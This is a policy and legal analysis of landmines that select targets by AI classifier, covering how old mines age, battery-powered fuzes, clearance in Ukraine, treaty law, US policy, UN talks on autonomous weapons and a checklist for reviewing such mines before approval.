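Argentine forces mined parts of the Falklands during the 1982 war. The clearance programme took eleven years and ended in 2020, 38 years after the war. In March 2019, King examined seven types of mine from coastal areas. He took the mines apart in a shipping container and tested detonators from behind it.

| Mine | Designed against | Condition in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| FMK-1 | People | Well preserved, could have worked for many more years |
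| SB-33 | People | Well preserved, could have worked for many more years |
| M1 | Vehicles | Heavily rusted, but some worked fully |
| No. 6 | Vehicles | Fuze seized, but heavy pressure or a shock might have set it off |
| No. 4 | People | Could not work as designed, but might have exploded by accident |
| P4B | People | Unlikely to work |
| SB-81 | Vehicles | Unlikely to work |

The mines' appearance did not reliably show whether they were still dangerous. King (2021) reports in *The Exploitation of Landmines in the Falkland Islands* that most of the SB-81s looked almost new, although their springs had rusted away and their detonators no longer responded. Some of the M1s were barely recognisable under the rust, but a heavy brass fuze body had protected their essential parts. The CISR study had found that a mine's outside generally matched its condition inside. That may hold for most mines,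 but a clearer who relied on it would have judged dangerous M1s to be safe.

Even specialists have misjudged how long these mines would last. In 2008 King thought it almost inconceivable that the steel-cased antitank mines on the tidal beach at Yorke Bay still worked. Later examinations of plastic mines found inland suggested that all the mines on the islands might be near the end of their working lives. The M1s he tested in 2019 show that a steel mine can still be dangerous after 37 years and exposure to salt water. They don't prove that he was wrong about the mines on the beach, because they came from coastal sand and may have stayed drier.

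Small differences in location or assembly can matter as much as the climate. Most of the SB-81s examined for the 2010 study appeared to work, while those from the coast in 2019 did not. The SB-33s from the coast were in better condition than those from inland, possibly because soldiers had screwed in the plugs more tightly. The carefully assembled mines that a manufacturer tests may therefore have a different lifespan from mines assembled by hurried troops.

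The programme did not remove every mine. One washed up near the capital, Stanley, shortly before King published his findings, and he expects that others may follow. The only types known to have washed ashore are two antitank mines, the SB-81 and the C3B. King is confident that neither would work, because the fuze and the detonator have failed independently in both types.

### Denmark, Jordan and Kuwait

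Sixty years after German forces laid mines in Denmark during the Second World War, clearance teams found that those which had been in contact with salt water had already stopped working. *Studying the Effects of Aging on Ammunition Under Water* (Neitzey and King, 2024) cites this finding, along with the explanation that corroded fuzes and chemical changes in the detonators caused the failures. In dry Jordan, however, CISR found that some Second World War-era mines still worked.

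A short war can leave a lot of clearance work, as it did in Kuwait. The company CMS reported destroying more than a million pieces of ordnance, including 350,000 landmines, on the 3,100 square kilometres it cleared, though some of the ordnance came from Iraqi ammunition stores rather than the battlefield. According to GAO, 84 people died clearing ordnance in Kuwait.

CMS found 1,977 American self-destructing mines, equal to less than 1 per cent of the number of mines it destroyed. The count doesn't show how many of the 84 deaths, if any, these self-destructing mines caused. Using the Kuwaiti death toll as evidence against them would be unfair, since most of the danger came from other munitions.

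Nearly all the mines in these cases are older and simpler than a target-selecting mine, and most have mechanical fuzes that need no battery. But both kinds contain similar explosives, and both are hard to judge from the outside. Two mines of the same type can still age differently a short distance apart, and people still have to stay off the land until someone has checked it.

### Does old explosive become easier to set off?

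A mine whose trigger no longer works is less dangerous if its explosive needs a hard blow to go off. The best recent test of this was on Amatol, a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate that armies used widely in both world wars. Novik and Christensen (2024), in *Increased impact sensitivity in ageing high explosives*, took samples from five munitions found in northern Norway, none of them mines: two German artillery shells, two mortar rounds and an aircraft bomb.

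The researchers placed a pinch of each explosive between two steel cylinders and dropped a weight on it. If the sample reacted, they repeated the test on a fresh pinch with the weight a little lower, and if it did not, a little higher. They used the results to estimate the energy at which half the drops cause a reaction. Published values for Amatol are about 30 joules, the energy of a 5-kilogram weight falling 61 centimetres.

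| Sample | Energy at which half the drops cause a reaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell, found on land | 31.6 J | 28.7–35.9 J |
| Mortar round | 15.4 J | 12.1–19.1 J |
| Mortar round | 13.5 J | 4.9–19.1 J |
| Artillery shell from a lake, after drying | 11.0 J | 8.3–13.1 J |
| Aircraft bomb | 7.5 J | 3.5–9.3 J |

Only one sample behaved as expected. The explosive from the bomb reacted at a quarter of the expected energy, equivalent to a 5-kilogram weight falling 15 centimetres. The Amatol in the shell from the lake was 22 per cent water when the researchers extracted it, and it reacted only once in ten drops of a 10-kilogram weight from one metre. After drying, it was more sensitive than fresh TNT. An explosive that seems harmless in a flooded field might therefore become dangerous after a drought.

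The study does not prove that ageing caused the difference. Novik and Christensen had no fresh wartime Amatol for comparison and could not trace the cause. They also cite a 1937 study that found similar mixtures to be as sensitive as picric acid, which is slightly more sensitive than TNT, so some of the samples may already have been more sensitive than textbooks indicate when they were made. The tests also struck small amounts of bare explosive, whereas a spade would hit the casing. Members of the public or disposal teams had moved all five munitions without setting them off.

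The result applies only weakly to new mines, because amatol is largely obsolete and more vulnerable than TNT. Its ammonium nitrate absorbs water and can form sensitive compounds with some metals. Novik and Christensen report that earlier tests of TNT and another explosive, PETN, from old munitions found that they had not become less sensitive over eight decades. Even if ageing does not make a charge easier to set off, it does not make it safe. *Analysis of samples of high explosives extracted from explosive remnants of war* identifies a tacit assumption among decision makers that ammunition slowly becomes harmless if left alone.

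King's Falklands work found that the main charges of all seven types could still detonate, but he considers that everyday events such as bonfires or digging would not supply enough energy to set off a main charge without a detonator. The danger rises sharply when a working detonator remains inside, as in the TNT blocks that exploded in the Cambodian fire tests. A target-selecting mine with a flat battery normally still contains both the main charge and a working detonator.

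### Why a silent mine may not be dead

A flat battery normally disables an electronic mine's designed trigger within months, whereas rust may take decades to disable a mechanical one. This advantage helps clearers only if they know that the battery is flat, because a mine that does not react may still have power and react to a signal that the clearer has not yet produced.

The 22-day wait for Gator duds (the 15-day maximum timer setting plus a 50 per cent margin) deals with part of this uncertainty. Bomb-disposal teams then normally blow up each dud from a distance, where it lies.

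Waiting 22 days protects the team if the timer runs slow. If the timer has stopped altogether, the battery may power the sensors for another three months. Adding the same 50 per cent margin to the battery's maximum life of 120 days would mean waiting 180 days. Even then, the charge and detonator would remain, so the team would still have a reason to destroy the mine from a distance.

Clearers also need a date from which to count a mine's life. If the army did not record when it laid the mine, they have to count from the last day on which anyone could have laid it. If operators can extend the mine's life by radio, clearers have to count from the last day on which operators could have sent a command.

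The strongest argument against relying on a dead battery to make a mine safe is that CMS staff in Kuwait saw apparent Gator duds explode more than a year after the war. The staff may have misidentified the mines, since Czech antitank mines were reported to explode by themselves during the clean-up after the same war. Nobody appears to have recovered enough evidence to determine which type they were, but the danger to a clearer standing nearby is much the same with either.

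A mine that has stopped working may also start working again when conditions change. A battery too cold to fire the mine in winter may recover enough in spring. Neitzey and King warn that when munitions come out of the water, exposure to air may reverse some of the changes that disabled them. Their warning is about munitions in general, and nobody appears to have tested whether a waterlogged electronic mine can recover as it dries out. Until someone does, clearers have good reason to treat a mine from a drained field as live.

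Better battery data would reduce the guesswork. In 2020 GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, finished a study in Colombia that aged common batteries under various conditions to find out how long battery-powered improvised bombs could last. An army could test the batteries in its own mines the same way, connected to the actual circuit, and give deminers the longest battery life as well as the average.

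### The area to search stays the same

Self-destruction can remove nearly all the mines in a field without much reducing the area that clearers have to check. The Volcano strip of 960 mines covers about 13 hectares. If 2 per cent fail to self-destruct, 19 mines remain, or roughly one per football pitch. Clearers don't know where the mines are, so they have to search all 13 hectares. If better timers cut the number from 19 to 2, fewer people would be hurt, but the search would cover the same area.

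Mines that did explode can slow the search, because they scatter metal fragments and a detector reacts to each one. Scatterable mines start out on the surface, though, where a drone may be able to photograph them. Waiting 180 days for the batteries to run down makes the work safer, but by then grass or blowing sand may have hidden the mines. A drone survey soon after the fighting, followed by clearance once the batteries should be flat, would avoid some of this problem.

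In 2008 King suggested that authorities could fence off some low-priority minefields and wait, since the mines might gradually neutralise themselves. The Falklands results weaken the case, because some types of mine there could have worked for many more years. Waiting makes more sense for electronic mines, but mainly in the first months. After that, the remaining danger comes from the charge and detonator, which may change very little in 20 years, and farmers lose every harvest while they wait.

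### Sensor-fuzed mines in Ukraine

Deminers developed many of their methods for mines that react to being stepped on, driven over, pulled or lifted. A team could search an area, identify any mine they found and destroy it on the spot. If the team had to move a mine, they could first shift it from a distance, for example with a rope. If nothing exploded, the mine probably had no booby trap underneath.

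Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026) argue in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* that pulling a mine from a distance is no longer a reliable test of whether it is safe to approach. Some new fuzes can respond to someone's approach, a change in the magnetic field, a disturbance or a combination of these, and can also delay the explosion by a set time. A mine that does not explode when a team pulls it may explode an hour later, when someone walks over to it. The team may have to take the fuze partly apart to find out what state it is in, and doing so could set off the mine.

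A deminer who recognises a mine may still not know what will trigger it. Soldiers can now fit the TM-62M, a Cold War antitank mine normally set off by pressure, with a programmable electronic fuze. The third edition of GICHD's *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine* has more than 60 new entries, but a guide to types cannot show how someone programmed a particular fuze.

The POM-3 senses footsteps, so even approaching it is dangerous. Teams can first search for such mines with a robot or drone. Hewitson and Timtchenko see more promise in using drones, machine vision and other data to locate and identify threats early than in machines that remove explosives faster. Cameras will still have difficulty detecting mines under leaves or soil, and software trained on pictures of new mines may not recognise one that has faded or lost part of its casing.

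Humanitarian teams have not yet encountered many of the most dangerous combinations, because these are mostly in areas where the two armies are still fighting. Hewitson and Timtchenko point to high casualty rates among military disposal teams as a warning. They expect safer procedures to cause significant delays and raise costs. That seems likely, since a team that cannot approach a mine needs equipment to do the work of a person with a detector. Some of these mines may be easier to deal with by the time peace comes because their batteries will be flat, but only if clearers can find out which fuzes the mines have and how long the power lasts.

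### What to require before laying

GAO distinguishes three tasks that armies sometimes confuse. Reporting means sending a message that a minefield exists, recording means writing down everything relevant about it, and marking means making its edges visible on the ground. Commanders about to cross the field need the report, teams clearing the mines years later need the record, and farmers need the marking.

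For scatterable mines, Amended Protocol II requires a record of the estimated area, the number and types of mines, the date and time of laying, and the self-destruct period. For a target-selecting mine, clearers should also have a record of what sets it off, which software version it carries, what it does when its voltage falls, whether it reacts to movement or to a metal detector, and the longest time its battery could last. A buyer can require these details in the contract, along with X-ray images and inert samples for training. Someone outside the unit that lays the mines should hold copies of the records, with a rule for releasing those copies after a ceasefire.

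The Protocol also requires all mines produced since it took effect, including anti-vehicle mines, to be marked with the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. Paint and paper labels may not last as long as the explosive, so a buyer should ask for letters stamped into a material that does not rust. In Cambodia, Type 72 mines that had lost their green rubber covers looked so different that people who knew only the new version might not have recognised them. An army can artificially age inert mines and add photographs of them to its training material.

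Antipersonnel mines made since 1997 must also give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that of a single 8-gram piece of iron. The Protocol sets no such minimum for anti-vehicle mines. GICHD's *Guide to the Ageing of Explosive Ordnance in the Environment* warns that rust can weaken the signal, and CISR found that corrosion could make an old Type 72 difficult or impossible to find with a metal detector. An electronic mine should be easier to detect at first, because it contains a battery and wiring. A buyer can make sure that it stays detectable by specifying a piece of corrosion-resistant metal and testing the signal again after artificial ageing.

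The design can also protect people who eventually find the mine. The PMN-2 keeps its detonator out of line with the rest of the explosive until someone triggers the mine. A target-selecting mine could do the same until it fires, so a dud would be less likely to explode when a child picked it up. A reviewer should check that the detonator stays out of line when the power fails, and ask clearance specialists to examine new and aged inert mines before the army signs the contract.

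## Deciding whether such a mine may be used

A mine can meet every technical requirement in a contract and still be illegal for the army that buys it. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its member states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This duty begins during development, so a reviewer can stop a project before production starts.

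### Does the Mine Ban Treaty cover it?

The treaty applies to mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", as quoted in a guide to landmines by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. A mine whose classifier lets it explode only near soldiers still fits this definition, because soldiers are people, and the treaty makes no exception for mines that spare civilians.

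Using software to set off a mine in response to a person's presence does not exempt it from the ban. A developer might argue that the person only supplies data to the software, but that reasoning would also exempt a pressure plate, because a spring and a firing pin stand between the foot and the charge. A munition falls outside the definition if an operator decides on each explosion, but not if the operator only switches the minefield on in the morning.

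Amended Protocol II defines antipersonnel mines as those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person's presence. The Mine Ban Treaty's definition omits "primarily", so a mine that attacks both tanks and infantry is an antipersonnel mine under that treaty even if tanks are its main target. A state party that buys an anti-vehicle mine may therefore be buying a prohibited weapon if the operator can select "person" from a menu, or if a software update could add that option. The reviewer has to examine every setting and re-examine the mine after each update.

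Sensitive anti-vehicle mines are harder to classify. The treaty allows them to have anti-handling devices against deliberate tampering. Governments have long disagreed about anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident, such as those with tilt rods. A cautious reviewer would reject any anti-vehicle mine that someone can set off just by walking past.

The ban also applies long before a mine is laid. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026), and they may not help anyone else do so. A member state that develops an AI antipersonnel mine breaks the treaty even if the mine never leaves the laboratory. A member that supplies a classifier or training data to another country's project would probably break it too.

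### Leaving the treaty, and suspending it

A state may leave the treaty by giving six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes them as citing the "security situation in our region". Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. The remaining members regretted these decisions but accepted the five states' right to make them.

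If a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period for withdrawal ends, it remains a member of the treaty until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore could not have left during the war. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty.

Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used antipersonnel mines extensively since 2014, and that this gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The argument has real moral force because Ukraine did not choose the war, but it is much weaker in law. General treaty law lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the states that made the treaty did not foresee the change. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the negotiators in 1997 considered and rejected a temporary exception for wars against states outside the treaty.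 Ukraine is fighting almost exactly that kind of war. The ICBL has a stake in the outcome, but the treaty's words "under any circumstances" support its account.

Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia sent formal objections to the UN. In December 2025 a meeting of the treaty's members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). This conclusion is strong evidence of how the members understand the treaty, though it is not a court ruling. If they are right, even developing Ukraine's planned AI mine would be illegal. Landmine Monitor 2026 found that Ukraine was already producing and using simpler antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

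The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty no longer have this problem, and some are preparing to produce antipersonnel mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. Production could begin as early as the end of 2026, according to Landmine Monitor as quoted by Common Dreams. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. A campaigner told reporters in Warsaw that Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about producing mines, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026). None of these reports mentions a classifier, but the five states could now add one to an antipersonnel mine without breaking the treaty, which still has 162 members.

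### What Amended Protocol II still requires

All five of these states still belong to Amended Protocol II, as do Ukraine, Russia and the United States. The Protocol regulates antipersonnel mines but does not ban them, and it also applies to anti-vehicle mines. It covers hand-laid munitions that an operator fires by remote control, which it classes as "other devices", so an army cannot avoid the Protocol by having a person fire the munition.

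Under the Protocol, a classifier does not reduce an army's duties, however accurate it is. Unless a hand-laid antipersonnel mine has a compliant self-destruct mechanism and a backup, the army must fence and mark the area, have soldiers monitor it, and clear it before leaving. The drafters protected civilians by keeping them away from mines or by limiting how long mines last. A developer who wants to rely on recognition instead would need the states to amend the Protocol.

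Armies must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. The Protocol lists things to consider, including the minefield's effects on local people for as long as it exists and whether the army could use an alternative. As part of the legal assessment, an army must therefore compare a target-selecting mine with other weapons and consider whether an operator-fired munition would be enough.

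An army must also give effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If it announces that its mines spare people without metal or people in vests marked "UN", it tells enemy soldiers how to cross and may also persuade farmers that the field is safe. The army should instead tell people to keep out, where the mines are and how long they could stay live, without mentioning the classifier.

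The Protocol also prohibits mines with a mechanism specifically designed to explode when someone uses an ordinary mine detector nearby. A magnetic sensor meant to detect tanks may have the same effect. Because the designers did not intend this, the mine could comply with the Protocol and still kill the person who comes to remove it. A buyer can avoid such mines by testing inert versions with the detectors that clearance teams use and rejecting any type that reacts.

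Once active hostilities end, each party must without delay clear, remove, destroy or maintain the minefields in areas it controls. A party that has lost control of a mined area must hand over its records and offer technical help. For a networked mine, useful help would include the codes and the control equipment.

### Verifying a target weeks in advance

An army that follows every rule on mines must still obey the rule of distinction. The First Additional Protocol also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. An air force can usually check a building shortly before bombing it, but the person who sets off a mine may arrive three weeks after an officer ordered the minefield.

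In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) examines when an army must fulfil this duty to verify targets if a weapon finds them itself. He divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the law permits, and identifying the particular person or object targeted. The duty concerns the actual person the weapon attacks, so it continues until someone or something has identified that person. Sari concludes that an operator cannot complete verification when switching the weapon on.

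Applied to a mine with a classifier, his four elements divide roughly as follows.

| Element | Before soldiers lay the mine | When someone approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Survey who uses the area | Sensors measure the person |
| Assessing reliability | Study the test results | The mine may notice a failed sensor |
| Deciding what the law permits | Choose a description of lawful targets | Nobody considers surrender, wounds or a ceasefire |
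| Establishing the particular target | Impossible | The classifier compares readings with the description |

The weakest point is the legal decision about whom to attack, because a mine may not be able to tell whether an armed person is a lawful target. The army can reduce this risk by choosing a narrow description of the target, such as a type of tank, but no description of people on foot is as reliable.

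According to Sari, the ICRC holds that operators must complete verification before they activate the weapon. For a mine that targets people, this is even more demanding than Sari's own view, because the army would have to know that everyone who might come within range during the mine's whole life will be a lawful target.

Soldiers who watch a site for a week and see no civilians still can't be sure that few will come later. If civilians arrive at random and at a steady rate, the result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with one passing every two or three days, or about 13 over the next 30 days. In wartime the rate may also change, because the front may move and families may come home. Sari cites a 2021 study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that treats how long an advance assessment stays valid as an open question.

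Defenders of mines can reasonably reply that if verification always required knowledge of the particular victim, every antipersonnel mine would have been illegal in 1996, when states wrote Amended Protocol II to regulate them. Those states evidently thought an army could lay such mines lawfully. But they tied the permission to fences, guards and time limits, which together keep most civilians away from live mines. The precedent therefore supports a mine on fenced ground under observation much better than one in an open field whose only safeguard is software.

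Critics of autonomous weapons object that when such a weapon kills unlawfully, no human may be responsible. The philosopher Nathan Wood, who with Lundgren criticised definitions of autonomous weapons that include landmines, replies that autonomous weapons vary too much for this objection to hold against all of them, and that for several kinds a human clearly remains responsible. His reply works fairly well for mines. A commander chooses the place and time, a developer sets the threshold, and a legal reviewer approves both, so investigators could question several people.

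But holding someone responsible for a death is no substitute for verification beforehand. Wood's defence is also strongest when people can foresee what the weapon will do, and it is hard to foresee how a classifier will respond to an unfamiliar winter coat. Critics such as Amnesty International USA call antipersonnel mines "inherently indiscriminate" (*Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally*, 2025). That is plainly true of mines triggered by a pressure plate. A classifier that worked would weaken the objection, but nobody has published a test of one, and the army that wants to use it bears the burden of proof.

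On present evidence, a reviewer could approve a timed anti-vehicle mine that recognises tanks, for use in places where civilian vehicles that resemble tanks are rare. An antipersonnel mine with a classifier would need a fence, a short timer and observers who could switch it off. An army that can provide all of these could usually let the observers, rather than the classifier, decide when to fire.

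### American policy since December 2025

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so its own policy largely determines what its forces may do with antipersonnel mines. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts seven US landmine policies since 1996. A mine with a shelf life of 25 years can outlast several of them, so an army may use it under looser rules than those in force when legislators approved the purchase.

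The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made the most recent change in a memorandum dated 2 December 2025. The memorandum replaced a policy that barred American forces from using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. No result appears to be public. The memorandum's interim policy stays in force until the secretary signs a new one, so it presumably still applies.

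| Subject | Interim policy |
|---|---|
| Persistent mines | US forces may not use them, and may acquire a few only for training and countermine work |
| Time limit | All activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup |
| Place | No geographic limits |
| Who approves use | Regional and other combatant commanders, who tell the secretary afterwards |
| Existing stocks | The services destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe |
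| Accuracy of target selection | No requirement |

The 30-day limit is stricter than Amended Protocol II in that it covers hand-laid and anti-vehicle mines as well as scatterable antipersonnel ones. The department argues that mines which reliably destroy and deactivate themselves "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". How well they do so depends on their failure rates, which are disputed, and on how many civilians come near them during the first month.

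One paragraph allows the services, "notwithstanding" the rules above it, to acquire advanced systems that an operator can activate remotely when a threat appears and deactivate when it passes. Read literally, this could exempt networked mines from the 30-day limit. The drafters may only have wanted to encourage a safer technology, but Congress could ask the department to confirm that the limit applies.

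The interim landmine policy does not require a mine to tell soldiers from civilians. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, where such a rule would naturally belong, exempts mines. An American target-selecting mine could therefore comply with the policy even with a poor classifier. It could also avoid the special review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons, though it would still need an ordinary legal review.

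According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States had used antipersonnel mines only once since the 1990s debate over the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had produced no new ones. Its allies' treaty obligations may limit what it does. When the United States loosened its policy in 2020, the Department of War wrote that it expected other countries to keep to their treaty commitments. In a joint operation, officers from a treaty state would have to refuse to help plan or lay an American antipersonnel minefield, however good its classifier was.

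### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

New rules on autonomous weapons could fill some of these gaps. An earlier expert report under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons includes limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

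Such limits would affect mines more than most weapons. A homing missile searches for minutes, while a mine may wait for weeks, and one truck can scatter 960 mines, each of which selects its own target. But the draft sets no number of days or square metres, so one government could consider 15 days a strict limit and another a year. Legislators who want a firm figure will have to write it into national law.

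Diplomats also disputed which verbs should define an autonomous weapon. According to Sari, a text of May 2025 described a weapon that can "select and engage" a target, and the December version restored "identify". Some states argued that the shorter wording would prevent loopholes, while others thought it would make autonomous weapons harder to distinguish from other weapons. The choice of verb could matter a great deal for mines. The longer wording probably leaves out plain mines, so a manufacturer could avoid the new rules by using a cruder sensor. The rules on mines would still apply, but a good agreement should not reward a manufacturer for making a mine less able to recognise a civilian.

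The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Decisions require consensus, so a single objection could have blocked it. Anews reports that states instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

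Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Its position may conflict with its plan for AI mines, because the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting humans directly would prohibit these mines. A weaker protocol might allow them. No new agreement is likely to bind anyone before 2028.

### Do armies need these mines?

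The main military argument for mines is that they help a small army defend itself against a large one. With few soldiers, the small army can use mines to slow an attack, steer the attackers towards its guns and protect its flanks. The Department of War calls mines a "force multiplier" in its memorandum for this reason. The argument is serious for Estonia or Finland, which each border a much larger country.

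Critics answer that the governments leaving the treaty did not demonstrate the benefit. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International said in Warsaw that during Poland's withdrawal nobody had produced data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. According to the Portal Obronny article, military experts credit the combined effect of many layers of obstacles. The lack of published data doesn't prove that the mines were useless, since armies keep such information secret and the effect of one obstacle is hard to separate from the rest. But a parliament can still ask to see the evidence in a closed session before paying for 15 million mines.

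The numbers argument also supports some mines much better than others. Anti-vehicle mines stop tanks, and the Mine Ban Treaty allows them. Antipersonnel mines add protection against soldiers clearing a path and against infantry attacks. Operator-fired munitions can do both jobs if the army has enough operators and the radio link works. A classifier adds little to an obstacle's strength, and it weakens the obstacle whenever it misclassifies an enemy soldier as a civilian. It is militarily useful mainly because it can spare friendly troops and let an army mine places where a pressure plate would kill too many civilians.

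Defenders also argue that modern mines do less lasting harm than the mechanical mines that still injure people decades after a war. They are right to the extent that even a partly reliable timer removes most of the danger to returning farmers. But when the United States offered Ukraine mines with batteries that run down, the campaigner Wareham replied that self-deactivation was "not enough", because deminers must treat every explosive object as if it might go off (The Moscow Times, 2024). Both claims can be true, since a timer protects farmers without much reducing the area that deminers have to search.

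Critics can also point to the record in Kuwait and the failed Volcano tests as evidence that mines do worse in use than manufacturers promise, although most of the duds had probably never armed. A timer also does not protect civilians who cross the minefield before the time runs out.

Commanders who think their mines are safe may lay more of them, and this objection is harder to answer. The effect could be large. If Poland's 15 million mines all had timers and 2 per cent failed to self-destruct, 300,000 would need clearing, more than twice the number of self-destructing mines that American forces used in the Gulf War. Nobody appears to have measured whether armies lay more mines when they trust them, so this is only a plausible prediction. An approval that caps the number of mines would guard against it with few drawbacks.

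American commanders in 1991 grew reluctant to use mines where their troops might later advance, and leaders in a 2018 test did not trust the operator-fired Spider. Critics of mines like to cite the first example, and defenders of autonomy could cite the second. In both cases, soldiers distrusted the weapon because they could not be sure of its state. They may well trust a target-selecting mine even less, since its crew would have to rely on the classifier to recognise them in the dark.

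### Four options compared

The table compares versions of each weapon that attack people, which is where the law and the evidence differ most.

| | Persistent mine | Self-destructing mine | Operator-fired munition | AI-selecting mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it spare a civilian who comes within reach? | No | No | Yes, if the operator can see who is there | Sometimes |
| Does it need soldiers on watch? | Only if the law requires a guarded field | Usually not | Yes, day and night | Not to fire, but someone should be able to stop it |
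| What happens if the enemy jams the radio? | Nothing | Nothing | It cannot fire | It depends on the default |
| What remains after the war? | Live mines for decades | Duds and a few live mines | Munitions that clearers must find or recover | It depends on the timer and battery |
| May a Mine Ban Treaty state use it? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does the US interim policy allow it? | No | Yes, with a 30-day limit and a backup | Yes | Only with a 30-day limit and a backup, unless the exception for remote systems applies |
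| Public evidence about errors and failures | Extensive | Substantial but disputed | Some, with mixed results | None for complete mines |

The earlier example of 1,000 mines allows a rough estimate of the harm to civilians. The front moves away after 30 days, and each position has about 374 civilian encounters in 485 days. The estimate assumes that a civilian who comes within reach of a classifier mine would have a 0.7 per cent chance of stepping on a pressure plate in the same position. It also assumes that 2 per cent of timers fail, that the mines with failed timers stay live for the whole period, and that an operator makes mistakes as often as the classifier but leaves after 30 days.

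| Option | Wrongful explosions if the error rate is 0.1% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent pressure mine | 924 | 924 |
| Self-destructing pressure mine | 21 | 21 |
| Operator-fired munition | 0.3 | 3 |
| AI-selecting mine without a timer | 312 | 977 |
| AI-selecting mine with a timer | 6.5 | 22 |

Adding a timer to the pressure mine prevents about 900 explosions, while replacing its plate with a good classifier prevents about 600. A classifier with a 1 per cent error rate makes the mine slightly worse than the plate does, because it reacts to people across a much wider strip. The operator-fired munition does best, mainly because it cannot fire once the operator has gone. Other assumptions would change these figures. A self-destructing mine with tripwires reaches farther than one with a plate and would harm more people, and a tired operator could make many more mistakes than a good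 classifier. An AI mine would also do better if its battery ran down before the farmers came back.

For attacking people, the operator-fired munition is the best of the four wherever an army can staff it, and the only one that most states may legally use. An army that cannot accept the risk of a failed link can more easily justify anti-vehicle mines with several sensors, a fixed timer and a remote switch than any mine designed to recognise soldiers.

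### Questions to answer before approval

A reviewer should have written answers to these questions, with the evidence attached, before recommending that an army buy or use a target-selecting mine.

1. Can any setting, fault or software update make the mine explode because a person is near it? If the state belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty and the mine has a setting for people, the review ends here.
2. What exactly must the sensors detect before the mine fires, and does it stay inert when a reading is missing or unclear?
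3. What are the false-fire and miss rates at the threshold troops will use, for each group of civilians and each season, and who ran the tests?
4. How many civilians does the army expect within range over the mine's longest possible life, and how did it arrive at that number?
5. Out of every 1,000 mines, how many fail to arm, how many miss the self-destruct time, and how many can still respond to a passer-by when the backup should have worked?
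6. How long does the mine stay armed after it loses contact, and can anyone extend its life by radio?
7. Who will watch the minefield, and which events oblige them to switch it off? The list should include a ceasefire, the return of residents and any movement of the front across the field.
8. Does a metal detector, a rope or an approaching deminer set off the mine, and have clearance specialists examined inert samples?
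9. Why would an obstacle without explosives, an ordinary anti-vehicle mine or an operator-fired munition not be enough?
10. How many mines may the army lay, in which areas and until what date, and does it need a new approval to replace those that expire?
11. Who will clear the land, and has the government set aside the money?
12. Which named officer will investigate the first wrongful explosion, and does that officer have the power to suspend every mine with the same software?
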